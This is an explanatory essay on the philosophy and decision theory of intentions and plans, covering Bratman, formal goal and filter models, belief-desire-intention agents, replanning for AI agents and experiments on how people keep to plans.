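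This is the no-regret condition, which Bratman introduced in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1999). According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, it requires that, at the end of the plan, the agent would be glad to have kept to it and would regret not having done so. The diner's policy meets both requirements, but the plan to drink the toxin meets neither, because the money is already in the bank and the drinker will only wish she hadn't been ill. Bratman can therefore support willpower without accepting everything that resolute choice requires. He also allows that regret is sometimes misguided, so the condition isn't an absolute rule.

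It is less clear how much the intention adds to the diner's reason to refuse the second glass. Like Thoma's television viewer, the diner seems to have a reason to stop even without a resolution, since a diner who never adopted a policy would regret the second glass just as much. The policy has a role in Bratman's argument only if the regret merely weakens the case for the second glass, so that something else has to count in favor of refusing.

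### Abraham's choices

Intentions seem to play a larger role when a person can't rank the options. In Broome's example, Abraham can save Isaac by never setting out or by turning back at the foot of the mountain. Turning back is worse than never setting out, but Abraham can't rank either against obeying God.

Suppose that a single utility function u made both of Abraham's choices acceptable. Setting out to sacrifice Isaac is acceptable only if

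u(sacrifice) ≥ u(never setting out)

and turning back is acceptable only if

u(turning back) ≥ u(sacrifice)

It follows that turning back is at least as good as never setting out. This is false, so no utility function describes Abraham. Mere indifference between the sacrifice and never setting out would not have led him to turn back, because the sacrifice would then be better than turning back, and he would go through with it once at the mountain.

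Some theorists represent an agent like Abraham with a set of utility functions (two are enough here) and treat one option as better only if every function ranks it higher.

| Function | Never setting out | Turning back | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac's life counts for more | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Obedience counts for more | 6 | 5 | 10 |

Both functions rank turning back below never setting out, so before he leaves, Abraham can rule out the policy of going to the mountain and coming back. At the foot of the mountain, he can no longer choose never to have set out. Neither of his remaining options ranks below the other on both functions, so if he considers only the options he still has, he may turn back.

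Bratman's remedy is that Abraham should adopt a plan and keep to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that there is a general rational pressure to keep to a plan as long as nothing is wrong with it. But another rule would have the same effect, which is to carry out only policies that were acceptable at the start. This rule compares whole policies and doesn't refer to what Abraham decided. (Either rule tells him to kill his son, which is a good reason to remember that the example simply assumes that obeying God has this kind of value.)

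Intentions are better tested by a case in which changing one's mind damages no trust. Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, credits the problem to Broome and retells it with Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a young man who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French. He decides to stay, then reconsiders and decides to fight. If he changes his mind before the first decision has had any effects, he has lost nothing, so no ranking of policies by their outcomes counts against him. Bratman still thinks that something has gone wrong, to an extent, because the young man's choices over time no longer fit together.

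Many people would say that Sartre's young man is entitled to change his mind. If he changed it every week, he would give little help to either his mother or the Free French, but a ranking of policies can take that bad result into account. The real disagreement between Bratman and the reductionist is about a single change of mind. Bratman considers the objection that an intention's role may be to settle matters only while the agent thinks the reasons strongly favor it, which the young man never thought. He accepts that appealing to this role alone won't answer the objection.

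### Pressure to change one's preferences

Bratman also appeals to self-governance. On his account, a person governs herself at a given time if her choices follow from a coherent view of what matters to her. To govern herself over time, her choices must also connect in the way that the parts of a planned activity do. He compares this to people acting together, each of whom intends that they succeed partly through the other's intentions, with detailed plans that fit together. Someone who decides in the morning how to handle an evening interview treats her evening self in roughly this way. McClennen had compared such a person to two selves who strike a bargain, but Bratman objects that the morning self will no longer be there to respond if the evening self breaks it.

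He then has to explain why someone tempted to break a resolution should care about these connections. Jordan Howard Sobel had suggested that some people value steadfastness for its own sake, and Rabinowicz that a plan may influence a person's later preferences. Bratman worries that this would be a concern for mere mental tidiness. He proposes that planners have self-governance over time as one of their ends. Someone who has resolved not to drink heavily at a party prefers to drink once she is there. But if self-governance over time matters enough to her, her resolution can lead her to prefer abstaining after all, and she then acts on her present preference.

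The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the change as a move away from the idea that rational people sometimes act against their current preferences, toward the idea that they may be under "rational pressure" to change them. This concedes much to the reductionist, because the person does what she most prefers at the moment of action, and an observer could describe her as maximizing a utility that includes self-governance. But her preference now depends on her earlier resolution, so the observer must know about the resolution to predict the preference. A fixed utility bonus for keeping resolutions wouldn't give the right predictions. A bonus large enough to keep her from drinking at the party might also lead her to drink the toxin, if she minded the toxin less than she wanted the wine. Bratman rules out drinking the toxin however large the bonus is, because she would regret it at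 the end of the plan and so would not be acting together with her later self.

For the young man, even the new end of governing himself over time may not make staying with his mother better than fighting, just as Kay's extra day on the beach didn't make the vacation better than the painting course. Bratman accepts this. He can say that the young man loses some self-governance by changing course, but not that he must therefore prefer to stay.

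Millgram, in a review of *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, the 2018 book that includes this argument, doubts that most people have self-governance as an end. Many long for passions that will sweep them away, and many take jobs that subject them to an employer's whims. He also mentions a battalion commander who carries out someone else's orders. If the commander fails to plan the necessary steps, he seems irrational for the same reason as a person running her own life, so self-governance is a doubtful explanation of the fault. This is a serious objection to self-governance as the source of the norms, but a weaker one to the norms themselves, since a commander whose plans are inconsistent will still fail to carry out his orders.

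### Projects without a plan

Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman agree with Bratman that choosing the best action at every moment can go badly, but deny that the remedy has to be a plan. They discuss Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move up one setting for $10,000, but he can never go back. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, so he always prefers to move up, yet at 1,000 he would be in agony and would rather have stayed at 0. His preferences are cyclic, so no utility function can represent them. On Bratman's view, he should plan to stop at some setting and stick to that plan, because he would regret repeatedly making small revisions.

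According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) trace the trouble to the vague goal of avoiding extreme pain. They make the same point with someone who takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web. One more second of surfing won't keep her from finishing, but enough of them will. She must stop in time, but she isn't rationally required to stop at any particular second. At many points she is rationally permitted to do something other than what would be best at that moment, and she must do so often enough to finish the memo. Whether she had planned to stop at four o'clock isn't crucial. Tenenbaum (2020) builds a theory of instrumental rationality around such permissions.

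An expected-utility maximizer with precise probabilities wouldn't face this problem. If finishing the memo is worth 100 to her and another minute of surfing is worth 1, she stops when the next minute would lower her chance of finishing by more than 0.01. The puzzle arises only if there is no such minute, because neither the deadline nor the standard for an acceptable memo is exact enough to determine one. That inexactness also makes a plan to stop at four useful, even if the time is arbitrary. Tenenbaum and Raffman can accept this, but they deny that she would be irrational if she had no plan, or had one and stopped at ten past four. They seem right about that, provided she finishes the memo and nobody was relying on her to start at four.

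Their view is at least as much of a problem for the reductive view as Bratman's is. They think the writer can work on the memo rationally without any plan, but that her rationality lies in how she spends the whole afternoon, not in a series of best choices.

### Advice for people with little time

A reductionist can accept most of Bratman's norms as good advice. Bratman says that intentions don't provide reasons in the basic way that desires and beliefs do, and that their force comes from how well planning serves what people rationally want. So a reductionist can add thinking to the decision tree as an action with some disutility, and compare habits of reconsideration by their expected utility, much as Bratman does. Someone with unlimited time to think would not need the filter, and would take the limousine whenever it was worth more than the cab and the friend together.

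In the abstract of a talk in Stockholm, Tenenbaum argues that Bratman's point about limited resources, if it works, should work against any theory of instrumental rationality that leaves out principles for future-directed intentions. On this view, the point isn't mainly directed against explaining action by beliefs and desires. A reductionist can therefore still say that the principles are instructions for using beliefs and desires efficiently.

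The reply explains why intentions are useful, but it doesn't show that they are preferences. A shopping list is useful only because people forget things, but it is still a list. Bratman's other reason for having intentions, coordination, doesn't depend entirely on slow thinking. Even a person who could compare every policy instantly might find two trains equally good. If a friend is meeting her, she has to settle on one so she can tell the friend which train she'll take, and her preferences don't determine which.

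Bratman conjectures that the answer may be different for someone designing an artificial planner. The designer can work out which strategies of reconsideration have the best results overall and build them into the machine, which might then keep to a plan when dropping it would obviously be better, as McClennen recommends. For a person this would be a kind of rule-worship, because the same person justifies the habit by its results and then ignores the results. The designer only has to justify the habit. The conjecture applies most easily to a machine that doesn't ask whether its own strategies are justified.

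## Three formal models of intention

To build the kind of planner Bratman describes, a designer has to represent the machine's intentions formally. Proposals include representing an intention as a set of outcomes the agent aims at, as a filter on its options, or as a way to reduce deliberation. Because these proposals are precise, one can check whether an agent with such an intention is simply maximizing expected utility.

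### Intention as a set of goals

In *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents*, Roy identifies an intention with the set of outcomes that would fulfill it. Two of Bratman's norms then become rules about sets. No intention is the empty set, since nobody can rationally intend the impossible, and an agent with two intentions also intends their overlap. If the traveller intends to arrive by Friday evening and intends to go by rail, she intends to arrive by rail by Friday evening. The overlap of all her intentions is her goal. If the goal contains more than one outcome, for example because several trains would do, her plan is still incomplete.

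Roy ranks options by how likely they are to achieve the goal. If chance is the only source of uncertainty, this ranking has an obvious utility function, which is 1 for every outcome inside the goal and 0 for every outcome outside it. The expected utility of a lottery is then

P(goal) × 1 + (1 − P(goal)) × 0 = P(goal)

Roy's theorem extends this to an agent that doesn't know the state of the world (whether there is a rail strike, for example) and may have a different goal for each event. The theorem requires the goals to combine in the same way as the events. The goal for "S or T" must be the union of the goals for S and T, and the goal for "S and T" must be their overlap. The goal for "S but not T" must be the part of the goal for S that lies outside the goal for T.

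Roy calls this last requirement "extremely strong". It implies that if S and T can't both happen, their goals can't share any outcome. In that case "S but not T" is just S, so taking away the goal for T must leave the goal for S unchanged. The traveller therefore couldn't aim to reach her friend's house whether or not there is a strike, unless arriving during a strike counts as a different outcome from arriving without one.

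A further difficulty is that Roy ranks one option above another only if the first gives at least as good a chance of the goal in every state. Suppose the train gives a 0.9 chance of arriving on time without a strike and no chance with one, while the bus gives 0.6 either way. Roy's definition ranks neither above the other. But if a strike has a probability of 0.2, the train has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the bus 0.6. The utility function can therefore agree with Roy's ranking at best where that ranking compares the options. Both difficulties disappear if the agent has one goal for all events and ranks options by their overall probability of achieving it. Such an agent reduces to an expected-utility maximizer without special conditions.

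The reduction produces a utility function that leaves out almost everything else the agent cares about. Roy describes it as no more than "coarse-grained". An agent guided by it alone would pay any price to raise its chance of arriving from 0.95 to 0.96, and wouldn't mind standing all the way. Roy therefore keeps this ranking separate from the agent's ordinary preferences and leaves open how to combine them.

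One way to represent a goal is to add a fixed bonus to the ordinary utility of every outcome that achieves it, like the traveller's extra unit for any outcome she planned. The agent still maximizes expected utility, but the objection to the traveller's bonus applies here too. Another way is to rank options by their chance of achieving the goal and use ordinary preferences only to break ties, which violates continuity. If the traveller's goal is to arrive and she prefers a seat to standing, continuity requires some lottery between a seat and not arriving to be exactly as good as standing for certain. But any risk of not arriving makes the lottery worse than standing, and with no risk it is better.

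### Measuring intention from behavior

An observer can also use the goal model in reverse, to judge from an agent's policy whether it was aiming at something. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes two measures of this kind for agents in a Markov decision process, partly to help assign responsibility when an autonomous system causes harm. "Agency" is the difference between the highest and the lowest probability of an event that any policy could produce. The "intention quotient" shows where the agent's own policy falls in that range:

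(P(event under the agent's policy) − lowest P) / (highest P − lowest P)

Suppose a self-driving car could make the chance of hitting a pedestrian as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9, and its policy makes it 0.7. Its agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and its intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.75. A quotient of 1 would mean that the policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns 1 to hitting the pedestrian and 0 to not hitting them.

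The quotient alone can't separate what an agent intends from what it merely foresees. Van Hees and Roy (2007), in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality*, discuss Bratman's example of two bombers. One bombs a munitions plant, knowing that this will kill the children in the school next door. The other bombs in order to kill the children and so terrorize the population. If they drop the same bombs on the same place, the quotient for the children's deaths is the same for both. Bratman's test is to ask what each would do if the children were somewhere else. Only the second bomber would change his target. Cano Córdoba's method also generates counterfactual variants of a scenario to gather more evidence, which would help here if one of the variants moved the school.

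### Choosing among the best policies

Van Hees and Roy also consider intentions to act. Their ideal agent can solve any decision tree without effort, and its intentions satisfy these requirements:

- The intended outcomes are consistent, as in Roy's model.
- The agent can carry out all its intended actions in a single course of events.
- Some intended course of action guarantees an intended outcome.
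- The intended actions add up to a complete policy for every point the agent can reach by following it.
- The agent intends no policy unless it also intends every better one.

The other requirements simplify the last one. The agent can't intend two complete policies, because it couldn't carry out both. It therefore intends exactly one, which must be a best policy. The intention adds only a choice between policies that tie for best. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, reaches a similar conclusion for games, namely that for ideal players the notion of a strategy already covers plans and intentions.

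The requirement of a guarantee is too strict for ordinary intentions. Suppose the traveller will take the train if it runs and the bus if there is a strike. Under this requirement, she can intend to arrive by train or bus, but not to arrive by train, because no policy guarantees a train. Van Hees and Roy defend this result by noting that people can intend to buy a lottery ticket but not to win the lottery. But a train that runs four times out of five isn't much like a lottery, and most people would say that she intends to take it.

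Reducing intentions to policies also assumes that intentions have no effects of their own, but they can. The bomber who meant to kill the children may be prosecuted for war crimes, although both bombers carried out the same bombing. To represent this, van Hees and Roy add an earlier chance event that determines whether the school is empty. The policy of the bomber who meant to kill the children is "bomb only when the children are there", and the other's is "always bomb". They then let the payoff depend on the policy as well as on what happens.

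This goes further than a history-based utility function, because the payoff depends on what the agent would have done in a branch that never happened. The agent can still choose the policy with the highest expected payoff. But the proof that a best policy remains best when the agent reconsiders it no longer applies, since changing a policy at one point can change the payoff in branches that don't pass through that point. Van Hees and Roy don't say which preferences would justify such a payoff function.

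Kavka's toxin puzzle is a harder case. Van Hees and Roy represent forming the intention to drink as a move in the tree, and require that an agent who intends to make this move also intends to drink. This requirement excludes the policy with the highest payoff, which is to form the intention and then not drink. They prove that wherever an agent can form an intention to do something and later do something else, some payoffs make the consistency requirement incompatible with choosing the best policy.

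One solution is to treat the requirement as a limit on which policies are available and to maximize expected utility within that limit. The agent then drinks the toxin, as Gauthier recommends. But its choice now depends on a rule about intentions as well as on its utilities.

### Intention as a filter

Bratman's filter removes options that conflict with a plan. Under uncertainty, few options make a plan certain to succeed or certain to fail, so Roy uses a threshold t. The agent considers only options that give its goal a probability of at least t and chooses the best of these by its ordinary preferences. If t is 0, the agent is an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

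Suppose the traveller has planned to visit a friend, which is worth 0.5 to her. She then hears about a concert at the same time, which is worth 1. Her threshold is 0.8.

| Option | Probability of the visit | Expected utility | Passes the filter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit for certain | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| Concert for certain | 0 | 1 | no |
| Visit with probability 0.9, otherwise concert | 0.9 | 0.55 | yes |

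If she can have either the visit or the concert, she takes the visit, because the filter removes the concert. If she can have either the visit or the mixture, she takes the mixture, because both pass the filter and 0.55 is more than 0.5. These choices violate independence. The mixture is a 0.9 chance of the visit and a 0.1 chance of the concert, so someone who takes the visit over the concert should also take the visit over the mixture. No utility function fits both choices, since the first requires the visit to be worth more than the concert and the second requires the reverse.

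The same numbers make her dynamically inconsistent. Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the concert has sold out, in which case she visits her friend. Otherwise she can choose either. Before she finds out, the policy of going to the concert if tickets remain gives her a 0.9 chance of visiting her friend, so it passes the filter and she adopts it. Then she learns that tickets remain. Going to the concert now leaves no chance of the visit, so the filter removes that option and she visits her friend. Her utilities haven't changed, and she has updated her beliefs correctly. If she foresaw this, she would pay up to 0.05 to have someone buy the ticket for her automatically.

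She could avoid the inconsistency by being resolute, applying the filter once, to whole policies, and carrying out the policy she chose. But she would then go to the concert while still intending to visit her friend, which is the kind of choice a filter should prevent. She would also have reason to take all the risk the threshold allows. The best mixture that passes the filter gives the visit a probability of exactly 0.8 and is worth 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6. People who accept some risk of missing a visit don't usually look for ways to benefit from that risk.

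Setting t at 1 removes the conflict, because the filter then excludes the policy of going to the concert if she can from the start. But it also excludes any journey that might go wrong, so in most real situations it would leave her with no options.

Roy sees a different problem. He claims that removing options destroys continuity unless t is 0, so he leaves the general case open and points out only that a utility function exists when every removed option is exactly as good as some remaining one. But removing options doesn't seem to destroy continuity among the options that remain. If two lotteries each give the visit a probability of at least 0.8, so does any mixture of them. So if the traveller ranks a third lottery between those two, the mixture that is exactly as good as the third also passes the filter. Her original utility function still ranks all the remaining options.

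Continuity fails only if one ranks the removed options too. Roy considers a ranking that ties them all at the bottom. In this ranking, the mixture worth 0.6 is better than the visit for certain, which is better than the concert for certain. Continuity therefore requires some lottery between the mixture and the concert to be exactly as good as the visit. No such lottery exists, because the mixture alone is better than the visit, and adding any further chance of the concert takes the probability of the visit below 0.8, which sends the lottery to the bottom. Roy instead rejects this ranking because the agent would still have to consider every option, so the filter would save no thought.

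Plans also let people ignore detail, and Roy models this by grouping options. Suppose an agent on its way to the airport can take a cab, worth 6, or a bus, worth 5, and missing the flight is worth 0. It treats all options that give the cab a probability of at least 0.8 as one option, and does the same for the bus. Roy suggests ranking one group at least as high as another if the agent finds some member of the first at least as good as some member of the second. The cab group contains options worth from 4.8 to 6, and the bus group from 4 to 5.2. The ranges overlap, so each group must rank at least as high as the other, and the agent can no longer prefer the cab. A threshold above 6/7 would separate the groups, but the agent would have to know the utilities in some detail to find it.

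### Intention as saved thought

In a simpler model, an intention is a stored decision that the agent keeps until the expected gain from rethinking it exceeds the utility lost by doing so. Suppose rethinking lowers utility by 1 and has a 20% chance of finding a plan that is better by 3. The expected gain is 0.6, so the agent should keep its plan. It should rethink only if the chance is above one third.

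This model reduces to expected utility most easily, because rethinking is another move in the tree, worth 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. The plan still matters, though, because two travellers with the same utilities, one settled on the train and the other on the bus, will both decide against rethinking and so travel differently. To predict this, a modeller has to include each traveller's plan in the description of her situation, just like a ticket she has already bought.

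Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, develops the idea for AI agents whose plans go wrong partway through, for instance because someone cancels a flight they had booked. Gaurav Tewari works at the investment firm Omega Venture Partners. In the model, d is the share of the remaining actions that the agent has to recheck, including those that depend on a failed action. The agent compares three values:

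- Repairing the plan: V − (cost of the repair) − (loss of quality) − σ × (actions changed)
- Making a new plan: V − (cost of planning) − σ × (actions changed)
- Giving up: W

V is the value of the best plan now available, and W is the value of the best alternative to pursuing the goal. The "stability price" σ is the utility that other people or agents lose each time a plan they were relying on changes. Repair lowers utility more as the damage d grows, while making a new plan lowers it by a fixed amount. The best policy is therefore to repair the plan when damage is below a threshold, and otherwise to make a new plan or give up the goal.

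Tewari's illustrative numbers describe a plan with 30 actions left, with V = 40 and W = 30. A new plan costs 3 and makes 24 changes, counting both the actions it drops and those it adds. If half the plan needs rechecking, repair costs 2.6, leaves the plan worse by 2.8 and makes 3.75 changes on average. With σ at 0, repair is worth 34.6 and a new plan 37. With σ at 0.25, repair is worth 33.6 and a new plan 31. The thresholds work out as follows:

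| Stability price σ | Repair if d is below | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | make a new plan |
| 0.25 | 0.65 | make a new plan |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | give up |

Whether the agent should repair or replace its plan also depends on the plan's structure. If one of the 30 actions fails at random and each depends on the one before, the agent has to recheck 15.5 actions on average. If the actions form two independent chains of 15, it has to recheck only 8. With σ at 0, the agent should make a new plan after average damage to the single chain, but repair the existing plan after average damage to the two chains.

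Tewari also proves that if planning uses no resources and σ is 0, the agent should make a new plan after every disturbance. When planning uses no resources, Bratman's first reason for having intentions, the lack of time to think, no longer applies, and in Tewari's model only his second, coordination, gives an agent a reason to keep a plan. An agent coordinating its own later activities would also have this reason, but Tewari treats σ mainly as a loss to others and doesn't model how they respond.

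When disruptions are frequent and every revision carries a penalty, the best policy is often to keep a slightly outdated plan. The agent then follows a plan it wouldn't choose if it were starting afresh, but only to avoid the penalty. Its behaviour resembles resolute choice, except that it would switch if revision carried no penalty.

The evidence for the theory is indirect. Tewari compares it with a 2026 benchmark by Yuan and colleagues, who disrupted the itineraries of AI travel agents. Repaired itineraries kept 86–92% of the original content, while new ones kept 57–65%, and neither approach was best in every case. These results fit the model, but Tewari didn't use them to estimate its parameters, so a different theory with a similar threshold might fit them as well.

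### The regress objection

Deciding whether to rethink a plan itself takes effort. In Tewari's model, the agent may not know how bad the damage is, and measuring it takes effort. Measuring is useful only if the result could change the decision. Suppose σ is 0 and d is equally likely to be 0.25 or 0.5. Without measuring, the agent should make a new plan. If it measures and finds the lighter damage, it gains 0.86 by repairing instead. This happens with probability 0.5, so measuring is worth up to 0.43.

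But working out the figure of 0.43 also takes effort, and the agent could ask whether that effort was worthwhile. The statistician Leonard Savage, whom van Hees and Roy quote, suspected that any formal attempt to treat calculation as an act leads to "fruitless and endless regression".

The regress arises only if the agent must justify every step by a calculation. It can instead follow a simple rule, such as rethinking when a train is canceled but not when there is a rumor of delays. The rule may be the best one available even if the agent has never checked it. A designer can compare such rules over many simulated runs. For people, the habits of reconsideration that Bratman describes serve as such rules.

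This answers the objection about saving thought, but it complicates the reductive view. If the rule is a good one, an observer can still describe the agent as maximizing expected utility, once the time and effort of thinking are counted. It is less clear that the agent's intention is nothing but a preference, because when the rule applies, the agent hasn't compared keeping the plan with rethinking it. If a preference is just a disposition to choose, we can say that the agent prefers to keep the plan, but if a preference is a judgment, the agent has an intention and no preference yet.

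### Belief-desire-intention agents

Computer scientists have long built belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which are programs that keep separate records of their beliefs, desires and commitments. Much of the theory behind them starts from Cohen and Levesque's 1990 paper *Intention is choice with commitment*. It defines an intention as a special kind of persistent goal, which the agent gives up only when it believes that it has achieved the goal or never will. Cohen and Levesque also allow an agent to drop an intention when the reason for it no longer holds.

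Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, objects that this makes intentions too hard to give up. Joe intends to go to Mars so that history books will mention him, but then he finds out how unpleasant the training is. By the definition he must persist, because he hasn't been to Mars, the trip is still possible, and he would still like to be in the history books. If he were allowed to drop the intention when it became too burdensome, he would keep it exactly as long as its expected utility was positive. Singh argues that the intention would then be redundant, since Joe could do whatever is best at each moment.

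The objection is right about an agent that recalculates at every moment, but an agent that recalculates only occasionally still needs to know what to do in between. In Singh's own proposal, which is for agents of the second kind, an agent's commitment to an intention is the amount of effort it will put in before it deliberates again. A rational agent sets this equal to the utility it expects from the intention. Suppose catching a flight is worth 10, and two failed attempts to get a taxi have each used 3 units of effort. The agent has 4 left, so if the only remaining way to the airport takes 5, it must deliberate again. If the flight is still worth 10, it can then make a new commitment.

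Other models leave utilities out. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* (van Zee, Doder et al., 2020) represents an intention as an action paired with a time, such as buying food at time 0, whereas Cohen and Levesque had described commitment to a goal. The agent may intend an action unless it believes the conditions for it will fail, and it keeps its intentions as long as it believes it could carry them all out together. In the paper's example, a household robot can afford food or cleaning equipment, but not both. It could still coherently intend to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2 if it could rob a bank at time 1. If there is no other way to get the money, these intentions imply the robbery. The logic checks whether plans are possible, but whether they are worth carrying out has to be determined some other way.

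Rao and Georgeff (2013), in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, first published in 1991, convert a decision tree into a model of an agent's beliefs, goals and intentions. In their example, Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives, can keep his seat, run for the Senate or retire. His beliefs include all three options, but his goals don't include retiring. Keeping his seat is worth 200, winning a Senate seat 300 and losing the Senate race 100, so he should run if his chance of winning is above one half. His intentions are the remaining options that maximize expected value, so an intention formed this way is a best policy. Rao and Georgeff also agree with Bratman that earlier intentions raise new problems and rule out some of the solutions, but their conversion covers only how deliberation produces intentions.

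In *On the relationship between MDPs and the BDI architecture*, Simari and Parsons convert a BDI agent's intentions into a policy for a Markov decision process, and a policy into intentions. Suppose holes appear and disappear in a simulated grid, and the agent scores by reaching them. A policy that depends only on the grid will send the agent toward a closer hole as soon as one appears. A BDI agent that has decided on one hole and doesn't reconsider will keep going toward it. To match this behavior, the policy's states have to include the hole that the agent has decided on.

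Simari and Parsons's *Markov Decision Processes and the Belief-Desire-Intention Model* compares MDP and BDI agents on a grid called the TileWorld. The MDP agent consistently did better in small worlds, but its advantage was no longer consistent in large ones, where computing the best policy exactly was infeasible.

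## How people act when a plan stops being the best option

Psychologists have put people in much the same position as Simari and Parsons's BDI agent, which has already chosen a hole when a closer one appears.

### Keeping to the first restaurant

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Intention beyond desire*, had 50 students at Zhejiang University steer a hungry figure across a 15-by-15 grid. Two restaurants were equally far from the starting point, and the students had to reach either one in as few steps as possible. The instructions didn't mention plans or intentions. The students knew that at every step there was a 10% chance that the figure would drift at random into a neighboring cell they hadn't chosen.

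In the last of the ten trials, the experimenters arranged the drift instead of leaving it to chance. As soon as a student moved toward one restaurant and away from the other, the drift put the figure on the opposite side, two steps farther from the first restaurant than from the other. None of the students suspected this, and 35 of the 50 (70%) still went on to the first restaurant. Cheng and colleagues also simulated 50 agents that followed an MDP policy with a little random noise, and all 50 went to the nearer restaurant.

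Some of the random drifts in earlier trials left the two restaurants equally far away. The students then kept to their first choice in 30 of 41 cases, and the simulated agents in 26 of 52. This is weaker evidence than the last trial, because a maximizer may choose either of two equally good options. In the last trial, most students kept to the first restaurant even though this took two extra steps and went against their instructions. But they may not have cared much about the extra steps, since the bonus for playing efficiently was a fixed 5 yuan that everyone received.

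### Closing off options and planning ahead

In another experiment, 20 students came to forks where both paths were equally long. One path led to only one restaurant, while the other kept both within reach. The simulated agents had no preference between the paths. When the fork came after two steps, students took the path to one restaurant about 65% of the time, and after four steps they took it 86% of the time. When the fork came at the start or after one step, they took it about 43% of the time, which isn't clearly different from half.

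Cheng and colleagues repeated this online with 31 people, who took the closed path 64% of the time after four steps but 34% at the start. For another 30 people, the experimenters moved the restaurants slightly so that each path led to both. The preference then disappeared, so the layout of the barriers doesn't explain the preference.

Cheng and colleagues call this "self-binding", after Ulysses, who had himself tied to the mast. Ulysses gave up 2 units of utility by doing so, but these players gave up nothing by taking the closed path, so an expected-utility maximizer could take it every time. It is harder to explain why people keep their options open at the start and close them a few steps later, even though the two paths are equally good at both points.

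Evidence that people benefit from binding themselves has weakened. Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch reported in 2002 that deadlines help people overcome procrastination, and Cheng and colleagues cite their paper as an example of self-imposed constraints. *Replication of “Procrastination, Deadlines, and Performance”* (2026) repeated one of the 2002 studies with adults and didn't get the same results.

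The last experiment in the 2023 paper tested whether people settle on a later goal before they reach the present one. Twenty students collected dots on a grid that always showed two. Each time a student reached a dot, a new one replaced it elsewhere on the grid. If the old and new dots were equally far away, the students chose the old one somewhat more often, with odds of about 1.34 to 1. They also started toward it sooner, after 353 milliseconds compared with 405 for the new one. When one dot was five steps farther away than the other, they chose the farther one in 17% of trials if it was old and in 4% if it was new. The students seem to have planned one dot ahead, but they usually dropped the plan when a new dot was much closer.

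### Playing beside someone else

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, in *Spontaneous coordination with self-commitment*, later repeated the restaurant experiment in four settings, with 50 people in each.

| Setting | Kept to the first restaurant |
|---|---|
| Alone in a private room | 56% |
| Beside a program, on a shared map | 88% |
| Beside another person, on a shared map | 92% |
| Playing alone, with someone reading a book in the room | 86% |

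The players beside the program believed a person was controlling the other figure, so the 88% doesn't show how people act beside something they know to be an AI. Both groups on shared maps knew that the other player couldn't affect them and that both players could go to the same restaurant, but they still tended to avoid the other player's restaurant. They ended up at a different one in 70% of trials with the program and 66% with a person.

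The size of the effect is uncertain because the two solo groups differ. In the 2023 paper, 70% of solo players kept to the first restaurant, compared with 56% in the follow-up. With 50 people in each group, that gap could easily arise by chance. An earlier workshop paper, *Intentional Commitment as Goal Perseverance in Human Planning* (Cheng, Zhao and colleagues), reports the same 88% and 86% for the program and for a person in the room, but compares them with a solo rate of 70%. Against that rate, the effect of having someone in the room is only borderline significant (p = 0.054).

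### Planned and actual choices with money

The restaurant players had a simple aim and would have served it better by changing course. Economists have studied a different problem, in which people's preferences violate independence, so the plan they like best at the start isn't the one they would choose later.

Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and the Common Ratio Effect*, used real money to test four principles that together rule out the common ratio effect. They found that people violated "timing independence", which requires someone to choose the same option whether she commits before a chance event or chooses after it. A resolute chooser satisfies this principle. In McClennen's common ratio tree, a naive or sophisticated chooser would take the gamble if she committed beforehand but the sure sum if she chose afterwards.

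In 1999, Rachel Barkan and Jerome Busemeyer asked people to plan whether they would take a second gamble after winning or losing a first one, then let them decide again once they knew the result. After a win, some people turned down a gamble they had planned to take, and after a loss, some took one they had planned to turn down. These people resemble the naive chooser, although here the experience of winning or losing may have changed their attitude to risk.

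In *Are Bygones Bygones?*, Cubitt, Ruiz-Martos and Starmer (2010) tested separability on a tree with the same shape as McClennen's. Each of 377 people in Nottingham faced one choice for real money, between £8 for sure and a 0.8 chance of £14. Some faced it immediately. Others first had to survive either one random draw or six, with a 0.25 overall chance of surviving, and got nothing if they failed.

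| Before the choice | People who reached it | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48 | 56% |
| One draw | 50 | 48% |
| Six draws | 46 | 52% |

These differences are no larger than expected by chance. The same participants also answered hypothetical questions, and 55% of them violated expected utility in the direction of the common ratio effect. In one pair of questions, the share choosing the gamble rose from 54% to 88% when the experimenters divided both chances of winning by five. If participants had treated the later choice as part of the whole tree, they would have compared a 0.2 chance of £14 with a 0.25 chance of £8, and many more than half should have gambled. When asked for their reasons, only 4 of the 144 people who reached the choice mentioned anything that happened before it.

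This is good evidence against Machina's agent as a description of people, since that agent takes into account the risks it has already run. It is also evidence against McClennen's formal conditions, which don't require the agent to have made a plan. But the experiment doesn't test whether someone who has resolved to gamble will go through with it, because nobody had to decide in advance. Some participants may also have failed to combine the probabilities of successive draws. *When Allais meets Ulysses*, a later experiment on the common ratio effect, found that this failure depends strongly on how large the probabilities are.

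In *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (working paper 2007, published 2009), Hey and Lotito tried to sort individuals into the three types. Fifty students at the University of York made choices in 12 decision trees and bid for the right to play each one. The bids help because a sophisticated chooser will pay less for a tree if she foresees that she won't follow the plan she likes best. Hey and Lotito fitted a model of each type to each student's 24 responses. Slightly more students were naive than resolute, and very few were sophisticated.

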